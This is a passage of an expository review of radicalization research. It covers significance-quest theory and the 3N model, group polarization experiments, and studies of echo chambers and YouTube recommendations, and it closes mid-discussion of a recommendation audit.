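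In the theory, whether the need to matter leads to violence depends on a narrative, meaning a story or ideology about which actions earn respect, and on a network, the people whose respect is at stake. A violent narrative identifies a cause and presents violence as a proper way to serve it. Members of the network vouch for the narrative and give status to those who act on it. In *Making Violent Extremists*, Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues add that belonging to such a network makes the narrative come to mind more easily and seem morally acceptable. The theory's account of violent extremism is called the 3N model, after need, narrative and network.

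Suppose a man loses his job and feels that everyone he knows looks down on him. He needs to win back their respect, and how he can do so depends on what they admire. He can volunteer at a shelter if his friends and family admire people who help refugees, or plant a bomb if his friends belong to a militant group that honours bombers as martyrs.

Pontus Leander and colleagues (2020), whose experiments Kruglanski and colleagues describe, tested the peaceful half of this example. They asked Dutch adults how much their friends and family valued volunteering, then made some of them fail to reach a goal. The people most willing to help refugees were those who had failed and whose friends and family valued volunteering. In another experiment, American adults read about the Syrian civil war and Islamic State. Some read that most college-educated Americans favoured US military intervention, and others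 that most opposed it. Frustrated participants were more likely than the rest to adopt whichever view they had read was popular. This is good evidence that frustration does not automatically make people aggressive. But the only violence studied was military action by a state, and participants only gave an opinion about it.

### Violent and nonviolent offenders

*Quest for Significance and Violent Extremism* (Jasko, LaFree and Kruglanski, 2016) tested the theory on people who had acted on their extremist views. It used START's database, Profiles of Individual Radicalization in the United States, which then covered 1,496 people. Of these, 62 per cent had committed or plotted violence, and the others had supported their causes in nonviolent ways, such as money laundering or tax fraud. The study can therefore compare violent extremists with nonviolent ones, but it can't show why anyone in either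 group became an extremist.

Coders searched court records and press reports for eleven signs of lost significance, including unemployment, relationship trouble and childhood abuse. Ten of the eleven were associated with violence, seven of them significantly. The main analysis combined three economic signs into one index and two kinds of relationship trouble into another, and expressed the results as odds ratios. A group's odds of violence are its number of violent offenders divided by its number of nonviolent ones. An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's, so a ratio of 1 means the two groups have the same odds.

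| Comparison | Odds ratio | After adjusting for background |
|---|---|---|
| Most economic losses, against none | 4.32 | 2.81 |
| Trouble in both romantic and other relationships, against neither | 2.45 | 3.45 |
| Close friend in legal activism, against a violent friend | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Close friend in nonviolent crime for a cause, against a violent friend | 0.42 | 0.44 |

If half of the offenders with no economic losses were violent, an odds ratio of 4.32 would mean that about 81 per cent of those with the most losses were. Violence would then be about 1.6 times as likely in the second group, not 4.32 times. With the odds ratio adjusted for age, education, criminal record and other background factors, the 81 per cent would fall to about 74 per cent. Both differences are still large.

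The results for friends fit the theory less well. Offenders with peaceful radical friends were less likely to be violent than those with violent friends, as the theory predicts, but those with no radical friends did not differ significantly from those with violent ones. Jasko and colleagues suggest that having no radical friends may itself make a person feel insignificant, or that peaceful friends may hold a person back from violence. Only about 20 offenders were recorded as having no radical friends, too few to tell. People who already favour violence may also seek out violent friends. If this explained much of the association, one would expect relatives to matter less, since people don't choose them, and radical relatives in fact made no significant difference.

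A bigger problem is that the records did not show whether 57 per cent of the offenders had a job, or whether 76 per cent had trouble in romantic relationships. Jasko and colleagues filled the gaps by multiple imputation, which estimates each missing value from the rest of the data many times (here 25) and pools the results. They excluded from the main analysis any sign for which more than 80 per cent of offenders had no information, including all the measures of abuse and trauma. The results held up when they assumed a problem was absent wherever information was missing, and when they kept only the better-documented cases.

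These checks do not rule out bias in the records. Reporters probably look harder into a bomber's private life than a tax evader's. If so, they will find more failed relationships in the bomber's past even if both men had the same number.

### Radical and less radical settings

If people's social networks determine how they pursue the need to matter, feeling insignificant should be associated with support for violence mainly among people whose associates approve of violence. Jasko, Webber and colleagues tested this in four surveys, each comparing a more radical setting with a less radical one. In Sri Lanka, they surveyed 178 former members of the Tamil Tigers, who had fought for a separate Tamil state until 2009, and 157 Tamils who had never joined. In Morocco, they surveyed 260 people, some from an area known for terrorist recruitment and some from a less radical area. The two surveys in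 Indonesia covered 379 and 334 members of Muslim organizations with more or less extreme beliefs.

The questionnaires measured personal insignificance ("I feel that my life is worthless") separately from a sense that others deny one's group the recognition it deserves. Across the four surveys, the quest for significance was more strongly linked to support for violence in radical settings, especially where the group's significance was at stake.

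The Sri Lankan results are more mixed than this summary suggests. Resentment on behalf of Tamils had a correlation of 0.18 with support for violence among the former Tigers and -0.17 among the other Tamils, a difference in the direction the theory predicts. But personal feelings of worthlessness showed the opposite pattern, with a correlation of 0.18 among the former Tigers and 0.33 among the other Tamils. The researchers had no firm prediction for personal feelings, so this result doesn't refute them, but it doesn't fit the simple account in which a radical network turns private humiliation into support for violence.

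The former Tigers also supported violence less than their neighbours did, contrary to what the researchers expected. They had lost a war and gone through government-run rehabilitation. They may have changed their minds or answered the questionnaire cautiously.

It is also doubtful that the collective items measure a need to matter. One of them is "Tamils deserve special treatment". Someone who agrees is expressing a nationalist opinion, and nationalists may support an armed struggle for their nation without any particular wish to matter.

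### Humiliation and the wish for certainty

Surveys taken at one time also can't show whether humiliation came before support for extremism. People who back a losing armed struggle may feel humiliated because it is losing. David Webber and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem by combining surveys with an experiment. In their Filipino, Sri Lankan and American samples, people with a stronger sense of personal failure supported extremism more. They then asked American university students to recall a time when they had been humiliated. Kruglanski and colleagues report that, compared with a control group, Democrats among these students moved towards extreme Democratic values and Republicans towards extreme Republican ones.

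The same research points to the need for cognitive closure, the desire for a definite answer instead of uncertainty, as a reason. People with a stronger quest for significance had a greater need for closure, which in turn made extreme views more attractive and moderate views less so. A humiliated person no longer knows where he stands, and an ideology with clear heroes and enemies can give him a definite answer more easily than moderate politics, with its compromises.

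The experiment is better evidence of cause than any of the surveys, but briefly becoming a more zealous Democrat is very different from becoming violent. The humiliation also pushed each student further in a political direction they had already chosen, rather than giving them new politics.

### What the combined studies found

*Significance Quest* (Da Silva, Trottier and colleagues, 2024) pooled 42 studies from 17 reports. It separated the need for significance from the quest, the active pursuit of significance that the need sets off. Violent extremism was strongly associated with the quest, moderately with narrative and network (the other two of the three Ns), and weakly with the need.

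*The significance quest theory and the 3N model*, a systematic review, covered 84 studies from 31 reports. Findings from 74 studies supported the theory's predictions and findings from 29 contradicted them, so some studies must have produced both. The link between narrative and extremism was fairly consistent across studies, but the links from network to extremism and from loss of significance to extremism were not.

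Of the three, narrative therefore probably has the strongest association. Part of its lead may come from how researchers measure it. In the Sri Lankan survey, one of the three statements measuring support for violence was that suicide bombers will be rewarded in their next life. That statement could equally well measure a violent narrative, and two measures of nearly the same belief will naturally correlate.

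A defender of the theory could reply that the need should come last because it is furthest from the outcome. In a simple causal chain, the correlation between the two ends is the product of the correlations along the way. If the need correlated at 0.5 with accepting a violent narrative, and accepting the narrative correlated at 0.5 with supporting violence, the need would correlate at only 0.25 with supporting violence, even though it started the process. This is a fair point in principle, but it depends partly on a link between loss of significance and accepting a radical narrative, and the systematic review also found inconsistent evidence for that link.

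*Basic Psychological Needs and Extremism* (Wood and Hales, 2024) examined a wider range of needs, including belonging, self-esteem, reputation, meaning and certainty. It pooled 248 effect sizes from 75 samples with 30,082 participants and found an overall correlation between needs and extremism of 0.02, which is practically zero. This result is weak evidence against the theory because it combines two kinds of measure that should correlate with extremism in opposite directions.

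Some of the studies measured how far a need was satisfied, for example whether people felt that they belonged. Satisfaction had a correlation of -0.09 with extremism, so people whose needs were less satisfied were slightly more extreme. Other studies measured desire, for example how much people wanted to belong, and this had a correlation of 0.21. Both results fit significance-quest theory, but they have opposite signs, so they cancel out when averaged. A correlation of 0.21 is about as strong as the one in the earlier invented survey, where the shares were 60 and 40 per cent. For -0.09, the shares would be roughly 55 and 45 per cent. In an exploratory analysis, Wood and Hales found the same pattern for reputation, the need closest to significance.

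Wanting more respect thus seems to matter more than lacking it. This difference also helps explain why results on significance disagree. The Sri Lankan survey item "I feel that my life is worthless" measures a lack. A newer scale from Kruglanski's group includes "I wish I could be more respected", which measures a desire. Researchers could use either and report that they had measured the quest for significance.

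Some of the other results are hard to interpret because the studies used different measures. Wood and Hales report a correlation between needs and extremism of 0.19 for Islamист extremism and -0.21 for the far left, a contrast they find surprising. But the theory predicts a negative correlation where studies measured satisfaction, so the contrast may come partly from the questions researchers asked in each field. Wood and Hales found only three studies that clearly measured far-right extremism.

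Only 2 of the 248 effect sizes in these studies measured behaviour, as the number of people attackers killed, and 218 came from non-extremist samples, such as college students. Most of the studies were correlational, but together with the experiments they make it fairly likely that the need to matter contributes to radicalization of opinion. There is much less evidence on radicalization of action, and it depends heavily on records like those of the American offenders, which are missing most of the relevant entries.

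### A need that everyone has

Almost everyone has failed at something, lost someone's respect or wanted more of it. Kruglanski and colleagues also count the needs for achievement, status and belonging, and even the fear of death, as forms of the need for significance. A biographer could therefore find the motive in anyone's life, whether or not that person became a bomber. Wood and Hales accept that the vast majority of people who feel a need strongly will probably never become extreme.

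The theory's defenders reply that the need to matter leads to extremism only when it dominates a person's other needs, which seldom happens. Jasko, Webber and colleagues say that most people try to satisfy all their basic needs, so few sacrifice the rest for one. *Violent Radicalism and the Psychology of Prepossession* adds that when one need dominates in other animals, the imbalance is usually brief. People can sustain it for longer if they have a compelling narrative and trusted friends or relatives who believe it.

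This would explain why so few people become violent, but to test it, researchers would have to measure whether the need for significance had become dominant before any violence happened. The American and Sri Lankan studies recorded losses and dissatisfaction, but not whether a person's other needs had receded. If the only sign that the need for significance had become dominant is that the person planted a bomb, the explanation is circular.

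The theory makes a testable claim about what frustrated people will do in a given setting, but a much vaguer one about who will go to extremes. If Leander's frustrated Dutch participants had turned against refugees regardless of what their friends valued, that would have counted against the theory. So the charge that it can explain anything is too strong.

### Can narrative and network be separated?

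The claim about direction relies on narrative and network, but it is unclear whether these are distinct. Ellenberg (2025), in *The Socio-Ideological Means Model of Radicalization*, a dissertation that Kruglanski supervised, tested when each matters more. In the first four experiments, participants read one message that appealed to their own political values and another that described what a community of like-minded people supported. One message favoured voting in the 2024 US election, and the other favoured boycotting it. Ellenberg expected ambitious and self-confident people to follow the message about values, and others to follow the community, particularly if it was large or prestigious.

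None of these predictions held. Four further studies with different designs, including one about an invented technology at a university, also did not support the planned hypotheses. In the election experiments, a substantial minority of participants said they were likely both to vote and to boycott, and these participants tended to be more ambitious.

Ellenberg concluded that narrative and network are distinct in theory but "operationally inextricable". People believe a narrative because others around them endorse it, and a group holds together because its members share a narrative. If the group starts to recommend something different, it has created a new narrative. If a person's narrative no longer matches the group's, the group loses its influence over them. The network that matters is then the people who share their narrative, even if they have never met.

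The failed experiments only weakly support this conclusion. A sentence or two on a screen may not be enough to change whether people vote, and Ellenberg recognizes that participants came with settled ideas about elections. The positive evidence comes from exploratory analyses of the same 1,540 participants, so it needs a test on new data. Some people also seem to have a network without much of a narrative, at least for a while. Sageman's militants joined through friends or relatives and acquired the ideology later.

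The argument is more convincing as a warning about measurement. Someone who reads extremist posts every day is both absorbing a narrative and associating with the people who write them, so classifying the posts as either narrative or network in a questionnaire is arbitrary. The moderate associations that Da Silva and colleagues found for narrative and network may therefore be partly the same association counted twice.

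Ellenberg also allows a network to be imaginary, to account for attackers who act alone. Anders Breivik, for instance, saw himself as belonging to the Knights Templar. This lets the model cover cases like his, but many people read the same blogs as Breivik, and any of them could have imagined an approving audience. An imaginary network therefore cannot explain why he killed people and they did not.

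## Why do like-minded groups become more extreme?

People who follow their friends into a militant group may simply adopt its opinions, but discussion within the group may also make those opinions more extreme. In experiments, people who lean the same way on an issue tend to hold a more extreme version of their original view after discussing it together. This effect is called group polarization, and McCauley and Moskalenko include it in their list of mechanisms as "extremity shift". It could explain how a group becomes more extreme without recruiting anyone more extreme.

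### From the risky shift to group polarization

Stoner's (1961) master's thesis in management, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, tested the common belief that groups are more cautious than individuals. Stoner gave people a series of dilemmas and asked how much risk an imaginary character should take in each. Participants answered alone, then discussed the dilemmas in small groups until they agreed. The groups usually recommended more risk than their members had, on average, when answering alone.

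In one dilemma of this type, Helen makes a comfortable living writing cheap westerns and has an idea for a serious novel. If the novel failed, she would have wasted a lot of time and energy. Participants choose the lowest chance of success at which she should try it. Suppose five of them answer 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 in 10. A compromise would be about 5 in 10, but a typical group would settle on a lower figure, such as 4 in 10.

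For several years researchers studied this as the "risky shift", a move towards riskier choices after group discussion, and found it among people of varying ages and occupations in a dozen countries. Then they wrote dilemmas that produced a shift towards caution. In one of them, Roger, who has two children, a secure but badly paid job and no savings, is thinking of selling his life insurance to buy shares in a little-known company. Most people would advise Roger to be careful, and they advise even more caution after discussing his case. Discussion strengthened whatever people already favoured, which was risk in most of the early dilemmas.

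In a 1969 French study, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that discussion could also make political attitudes more extreme. Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization* puts their sample at about 140 male secondary school students. The students mildly approved of President Charles de Gaulle and mildly disapproved of Americans. After they discussed statements about each, both attitudes became stronger.

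David Myers and George Bishop (1970) sorted American high-school students into groups with relatively high or low racial prejudice and had them discuss questions about race, such as property rights versus open housing. The low-prejudice groups became more tolerant, while the high-prejudice groups became more prejudiced. The high-prejudice groups moved by more than a point, to -3.01 on a scale from -9 to +9.

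*Group-Induced Extremization* (Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, 1973) reviewed ten studies of this kind, all of which found that discussion made positions more extreme. The table gives average positions from four of them. On the scales that start at 1, a lower number means more risk or more agreement.

| Study | What people judged | Scale | Before | After | Shift as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
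| Moscovici and Zavalloni, 1969 | De Gaulle | -3 to +3 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 5% |
| Moscovici and Zavalloni, 1969 | Americans | -3 to +3 | -0.61 | -1.09 | 8% |
| Myers and Bishop, 1970 | Race relations (low-prejudice groups) | -9 to +9 | 2.94 | 3.41 | 3% |
| Fraser, Gouge and Billig, 1971 | Dilemmas where most people favoured risk | 1 to 7 | 2.42 | 1.67 | 13% |
| Fraser, Gouge and Billig, 1971 | Dilemmas where most people favoured caution | 1 to 7 | 5.27 | 5.45 | 3% |
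| Gouge and Fraser, 1972 | Social issues where most people agreed | 1 to 11 | 3.26 | 2.47 | 8% |
| Gouge and Fraser, 1972 | Social issues where most people disagreed | 1 to 11 | 7.33 | 7.56 | 2% |

Most of these shifts are small, and the one towards caution in 1971 was not statistically reliable. Control groups that answered twice without any discussion did not shift, so repeating the question does not by itself explain the change. In three of the studies, including Moscovici and Zavalloni's, participants gave their own opinions again after the group had agreed. The shift persisted, which suggests they were not only going along with the group in public.

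### What moves when a group polarizes

Conformity to an average also brings a group's members closer together, but it leaves the average where it was. Four people who start at 1, 2, 2 and 3 on the French scale and conform will all finish at 2. If they polarize, they might all finish at 2.5. A research summary from EBSCO, a database company, suggests that earlier experiments found conformity because they used topics nobody cared about, such as the lengths of lines in Solomon Asch's experiments. This may be part of the reason, but Asch's subjects also faced a row of actors who all gave the same wrong answer, and there was no group discussion.

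Group polarization also differs from camp polarization, in which two opposed camps in one population move apart. Myers and Bishop's students showed both, because each kind of group became more extreme in its own direction and the gap between them grew. But a like-minded group can polarize even when there is no opposing camp. Two camps can also move apart without discussion, for instance if moderates on both sides change parties.

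A group's average can become more extreme even though none of its members does. Lamm and colleagues give the example of four people at +5, +2, +1 and -2 on a scale from -5 to +5, whose average is 1.5. Discussion moves the one opponent from -2 to 0 and leaves the others where they were, so the average rises to 2. But the members' average distance from the neutral point falls from 2.5 to 2.

Lamm and colleagues think this accounts for much of the effect in the early experiments, where groups often contained a majority and a minority. The minority hears more arguments from the other side and feels pressure to agree. This can't be the whole explanation, since they cite a study in which individual positions became more extreme too, and they expect a shift even in groups where everybody starts on the same side. The difference matters for radicalization because discussion that only brings doubters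 into line makes a group more united but doesn't produce fanatics.

### New arguments

The psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur attributed group polarization to the arguments people hear. Members of a group that leans one way mostly know arguments for that side, but nobody knows them all, so in discussion they learn new ones from each other.

In a hypothetical group of five, each person knows two arguments for a view and one against it, all equally convincing. Everyone knows the same argument against, but their arguments for the view are all different. If they tell one another everything they know, each person ends up with ten arguments for the view and one against. Favourable arguments have risen from 67 to 91 per cent of those each person knows, although nobody has thought of anything new or put pressure on anyone.

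In a second case, all five know the same two arguments for the view, and each knows a different one against. Their opinions before the discussion should be the same as in the first case, because each person still knows two arguments for and one against. Afterwards, each knows two for and five against. The share of favourable arguments has fallen to 2 in 7, or 29 per cent, and the five no longer hold the view they started with.

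On this theory, the direction of the shift depends on which arguments are new to the listeners. The group's initial lean usually predicts the direction because people tend to lean towards the side with more arguments in circulation. If all five members had known the same three arguments, discussion would not have shifted their views.

Everyone in the example is being reasonable, since learning eight more good arguments for a view gives a person some reason to hold it more confidently. But they would be wrong to treat the arguments that five like-minded people happen to know as a fair sample of all the arguments that exist.

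Groups that contain both sides offer a good test of the theory. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates, on groups made up of two subgroups with opposed opinions. The gap between the subgroups should narrow if people mainly respond to arguments, since each side would hear many new ones from the other, but widen if people mainly compare themselves with others who share their view. The gap narrowed greatly, and the usual group polarization also appeared but was small by comparison. The narrowing was weaker on popular topics, presumably because people had already heard the other side's arguments.

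### Keeping up with the others

The rival explanation is social comparison. People want to live up to what their group admires, and they judge how well they are doing by comparing themselves with the other members. A man who thinks he is bolder than most will give Helen advice he considers bold. If he then learns that half the group is at least as bold, he may go further to stay ahead. When several people do this, the group's average advice becomes bolder even if nobody offers an argument. Significance-quest theory would predict much the same.

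To separate the two explanations, experimenters let some people see one another's answers without discussing them, others discuss without revealing their answers, and others do both. Opinions shifted significantly in all three conditions. Seeing other people's answers was therefore enough to shift opinions, but the results as a whole fitted the argument explanation better.

*Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defended the view that arguments alone adequately explain polarization. It replied to Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron, who had contended in 1977 that people shift because they compare themselves with others, and that arguments make the shift easier. Arguments may do this by helping people justify a shift they already want to make.

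Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis of 21 articles found support for both explanations. Arguments and comparison worked together, but the effects of arguments tended to be larger. This supports Burnstein and Vinokur's emphasis on arguments, but not their claim that arguments are enough by themselves. The difference may not hold outside the laboratory. People discussing an unfamiliar dilemma have many new arguments to hear, while members of a political group that has met every week for years have probably heard nearly all of them.

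### Us and them

John Turner and his colleagues later explained group polarization by identification with the group. They proposed that people who see themselves as members of a group adopt the position they consider typical of it. A typical position is close to the other members' positions but also sets the group apart from outsiders. The most typical position has the highest ratio of average distance from outsiders' positions to average distance from the other members' positions.

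Suppose four members of a group stand at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from -5 to +5. Their average is 1.5. The table shows the ratios when they compare themselves first with outsiders at -2 and then with outsiders at +5.

| Member's position | Ratio with outsiders at -2 | Ratio with outsiders at +5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.00 |

When opponents are at -2, the group's most typical position is 2, so members who adopt it raise the group's average. When outsiders are at +5 instead, the most typical position is 1, and the same group becomes more moderate. If the five members were only exchanging arguments with each other, a change in the outsiders would give them no reason to shift in the other direction. Isenberg's meta-analysis compared only arguments and social comparison, so it does not show how much identification contributes.

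If the theory is right, a group should become more radical while it compares itself with its enemies and less radical while it compares itself with fanatics on its own side. The second prediction doesn't always hold for militant groups. The theory leaves out competition for supporters, which led the older Armenian organization to copy its rival's violence instead of distancing itself.

People also become more extreme by repeating themselves. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members spoke about an issue and how often they heard others speak about it. Members who expressed the same attitude repeatedly became more extreme, especially in groups where people repeated one another's arguments and used them as their own. Repetition could therefore keep making a group more extreme long after its members have run out of new arguments.

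### Liberals and conservatives in Colorado

Most of the early subjects were students, but Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, studied 63 adult citizens of Colorado in ten groups. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and the rest from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. The groups discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative.

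*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) revisits the experiment and reports that opinions within the liberal groups and within the conservative groups became significantly less diverse. Even people's anonymous statements became more extreme and more alike, which suggests that they weren't just saying what their group wanted to hear. But the members of a group influence one another, so 63 people in ten groups provide far less independent evidence than 63 people questioned separately.

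Professional judges seem to be affected too. Schkade and Sunstein (2003) examined votes in the US federal appeals courts, where three judges usually decide a case. A judge appointed by a Republican president votes far more conservatively when sitting with two other Republican appointees than when at least one colleague is a Democratic appointee. Democratic appointees show the same tendency in the other direction. But group polarization is not the only possible explanation, because a single judge from the other party could restrain the other two by threatening to publish a dissent.

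People may not notice that a discussion has made their views more extreme. Jessica Keating and her collaborators (2013) had small groups of like-minded people discuss whether Barack Obama or George W. Bush was the better president. The participants misremembered their earlier attitudes and underestimated how far the discussion had shifted them. Former extremists may well make the same mistake. If so, they will understate their friends' influence when interviewers ask how they came to their views.

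### Discussions that do not polarize

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, has organized many discussions in which group polarization mostly does not occur. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, discusses the issues and answers the questionnaire again. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) describes one called America in One Room, which brought 523 Americans to Dallas in September 2019 to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Experts from both parties had checked that the briefing materials were balanced, moderators ran the small groups, and participants could question panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Fishkin and his colleagues reported that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most.

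Sunstein (2000) acknowledges that the groups in Fishkin's deliberative polls do not systematically polarize. He attributes this to the setting, in which participants receive materials with competing claims on each issue. That fits the theory about new arguments, since a balanced briefing supplies the arguments a like-minded group would lack. But deliberative polls differ from the Colorado experiment in having mixed groups, moderators and expert panels as well as balanced materials, so comparing the two cannot show which of these prevents the shift.

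In a Finnish experiment, Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä (2015) divided people by their attitudes to immigration and put some in like-minded groups and others in mixed ones. Both kinds of group had moderators and balanced information. The like-minded groups did not polarize in the usual way, and even people who began with negative attitudes to immigration became more tolerant. Like-minded company does not seem to be enough to make people more extreme if somebody makes sure they hear the other side. Mixing groups probably helps too, since the undergraduates with opposed opinions became much less divided just by talking to each other.

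Militant groups are unlikely to invite a moderator, but these results are evidence against the idea that discussion among people who agree is dangerous in itself. They also give some reason to expect that a single well-informed dissenter could slow a group's shift toward extremism.

### From a rating scale to a violent cell

Sunstein (2009) applies group polarization to terrorism. He writes that "terrorists are made, not born", and that terrorist networks often work like other closed groups of like-minded people. If members separate themselves from everyone else, they can dismiss whatever outsiders tell them, and nothing interrupts the polarization as they keep talking. In two South African trials of people who had taken part in killings by crowds, judges found explanations based on group polarization and other group effects persuasive and reduced the sentences.

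But the experiments don't show that polarization continues for as long as people talk. Moscovici and Zavalloni's students moved from -0.61 to -1.09 in their opinion of Americans. If every further discussion had moved them by the same 0.48 points, they would have reached the end of the scale after five discussions in all. Friends who regularly talk about politics plainly don't all come to hold the most extreme opinions possible within a few weeks, as they would if polarization continued at this rate.

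According to the theory about new arguments, the shift should slow down once members have heard each other's arguments. In the worked example, one full discussion left everyone knowing ten arguments for the view and one against. A second discussion among the same five people would add no new arguments, so the share in favour would stay at 10 in 11. Isolation keeps out new arguments for the group's view as well as arguments against it. To keep polarizing, the group would need something else, such as new events to interpret, constant repetition or the departure of its remaining moderates.

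The effect of group polarization also depends on which way the group's members already lean. If most members of a protest movement think violence is wrong, discussion should make them more opposed to it, just as it made people more cautious when advising Roger. Polarization can therefore help explain how a group that already leans towards violence comes to agree on it, but not how the group came to lean that way.

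The Italian and German groups of the 1970s that voted on whether to go underground probably fit best. By the time a majority was in favour, the minority would have heard more arguments on that side and felt pressure to agree, as Lamm and colleagues describe. But the members who had opposed going underground still had to leave their ordinary lives. A small change of opinion hardly explains that, and loyalty to their friends may have mattered more.

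Real cells may polarize more strongly than laboratory groups, whose members usually have little in common and go home afterwards. Members of a cell depend on one another, and isolation and threat may make them more willing to accept the group's judgement. But even a large shift in opinion would move them up only the opinion pyramid, and few people with radical opinions act on them.

The evidence closest to harmful behaviour comes from Thomas Dishion and colleagues (1999), who reported that programmes that brought delinquent adolescents together increased their problem behaviour. This finding is more relevant to a violent cell than ratings of de Gaulle are, because the researchers looked at what the teenagers did. But discussing opinions may have had little to do with the increase. The teenagers could also have picked up techniques from one another, found accomplices or discovered that breaking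 rules made the others laugh.

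## Do online echo chambers radicalize people?

Critics of social media believe that platforms polarize millions of people by showing them mostly what they already agree with, much as discussion polarizes a like-minded group. They call the result a filter bubble or an echo chamber, often without distinguishing the two. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that these are different problems and need different remedies.

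### Missing voices and distrusted voices

A filter bubble forms when software selects what a person sees. Someone who watches a few videos against gun control, for example, may get recommendations for more of the same and never learn what the software left out.

Nguyen (2020), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, uses "epistemic bubble" ("epistemic" means related to knowledge) for any community or network that leaves out relevant voices, with or without software. Filter bubbles are one kind. He imagines getting all his news from professors of aesthetics. They are intelligent and reliable and keep him up to date on opera and contemporary art, but he could entirely miss his country's slide into fascism.

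In an echo chamber, people may hear outside voices but have learned to distrust them. Nguyen's main example is the audience of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, which Jamieson and Cappella had studied. Listeners could read a newspaper every morning and still be in the echo chamber, because Limbaugh constantly attacked the "mainstream media" and gave them replies to opposing views that cast doubt on the integrity of anyone who held them.

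Hearing the other side should therefore help people in a bubble but may not help those in an echo chamber. Suppose a woman is 90 per cent sure that a claim is true, and a newspaper reports that it is false. If she thinks the newspaper is right four times out of five, her confidence should fall to about 69 per cent. If she thinks it is right half the time, her confidence should stay at 90 per cent. But if she thinks it lies so often that it is right only one time in five, her confidence should rise to about 97 per cent. Her reasoning is correct in all three cases, but in the last one she starts from a low opinion of the newspaper, and reading more of it will not improve that opinion.

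The Finnish groups that became more tolerant of immigration were probably in a bubble at most, rather than an echo chamber, since they seem to have had no reason to distrust the people who gave them balanced information.

### Following the other side on Twitter

Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, tested whether exposure to opposing views helps outside the laboratory. In October 2017 they surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later they offered a random subset $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organizations and other opinion leaders on the opposing side, but participants did not know its political slant when they agreed to follow it.

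On a seven-point scale, Republicans who received the offer finished 0.12 points more conservative than Republicans who did not. Democrats who received it finished 0.02 points more liberal than Democrats who did not, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

Bail and colleagues also estimate a much larger shift, of 0.60 points, for Republicans who correctly answered every question about the account's messages. Only 53 people did so, and the method attributes the whole group's average shift to them. If Republicans who paid less attention also shifted, 0.60 is too high.

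We would expect such a backfire in an echo chamber, but the researchers could not identify its cause. The Republicans may have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind, or they may have disliked hearing from politicians and pundits, who are more polarized than ordinary voters. The experiment shows that exposure to opposing views can fail as a remedy, but it doesn't show that the participants were in an echo chamber beforehand.

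### How much of what people see is like-minded?

The popular account of online radicalization consists of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: people mostly see like-minded content, algorithms cause this, the content makes their views more extreme, and more extreme views lead to violence.

The claim about like-minded content is roughly right for Facebook. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used data on all active adult users in the United States in 2020. The median user got 50.4 per cent of the posts in their feed from like-minded friends, pages and groups, 14.7 per cent from sources on the other political side, and the rest from sources in between. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources.

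But "like-minded" describes the source of a post, not its content. If a conservative posts a photograph of her dog, it counts as like-minded content for her conservative friends. Posts about politics made up 6.9 per cent of the median user's feed, and news made up 6.7 per cent. So for most people who see mainly like-minded sources on Facebook, political arguments are not most of what they see.

Most people who watch political channels on YouTube stick mainly to one kind. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) analysed the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. It sorted political channels into six categories, from far left to far right, including one for "anti-woke" channels, which mainly oppose progressive social movements. More than 70 per cent of people who watched political channels took at least 80 per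 cent of their political viewing from one category.

Most of them were not in an extreme category. The largest group watched mainstream channels on the left, while regular far-right viewers made up about 0.05 per cent of users. The far-right share of all viewing time rose from an average of 0.17 per cent in 2016 to 0.30 per cent in 2019, although the number of far-right viewers fell slightly.

### Do recommendations lead people to extremist videos?

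In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci suggested that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She argued that its algorithm kept recommending more extreme versions of whatever people were watching. Researchers call this escalation a "rabbit hole", whereas a filter bubble only gives people more of the same.

Early evidence seemed to support the idea that YouTube's recommendations lead people to more extreme videos. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Almeida, Meira and colleagues, 2019) analyzed more than 72 million comments on 349 channels. It found that users consistently moved from milder channels to more extreme ones, and that many people who commented on videos from the alt-right, a white-nationalist movement, had earlier commented on milder channels. But even if most alt-right viewers started on milder channels, most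 viewers of those channels may never move on to extreme ones, just as most activists never turn to violence. The comments also can't show whether viewers followed a recommendation or looked for the videos themselves.

*Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) found seven studies of extremist content, six of which implicated the recommendation system. But a study can implicate the system by showing that viewers could reach extremist videos. One of the seven found that a viewer could get from an anti-extremist video to an extremist one in two clicks, which doesn't show whether real viewers make those clicks.

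*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon et al., 2023) used sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate viewers, to test whether recommendations become more extreme as a viewer follows them. It measured the slant of videos from -1 (very left) to +1 (very right). As the accounts followed a trail of recommendations, the average slant went from -0.75 to -0.79 for the most left-wing accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for the most right-wing ones. The recommendations strongly matched these accounts' politics from the start and became only slightly more extreme.

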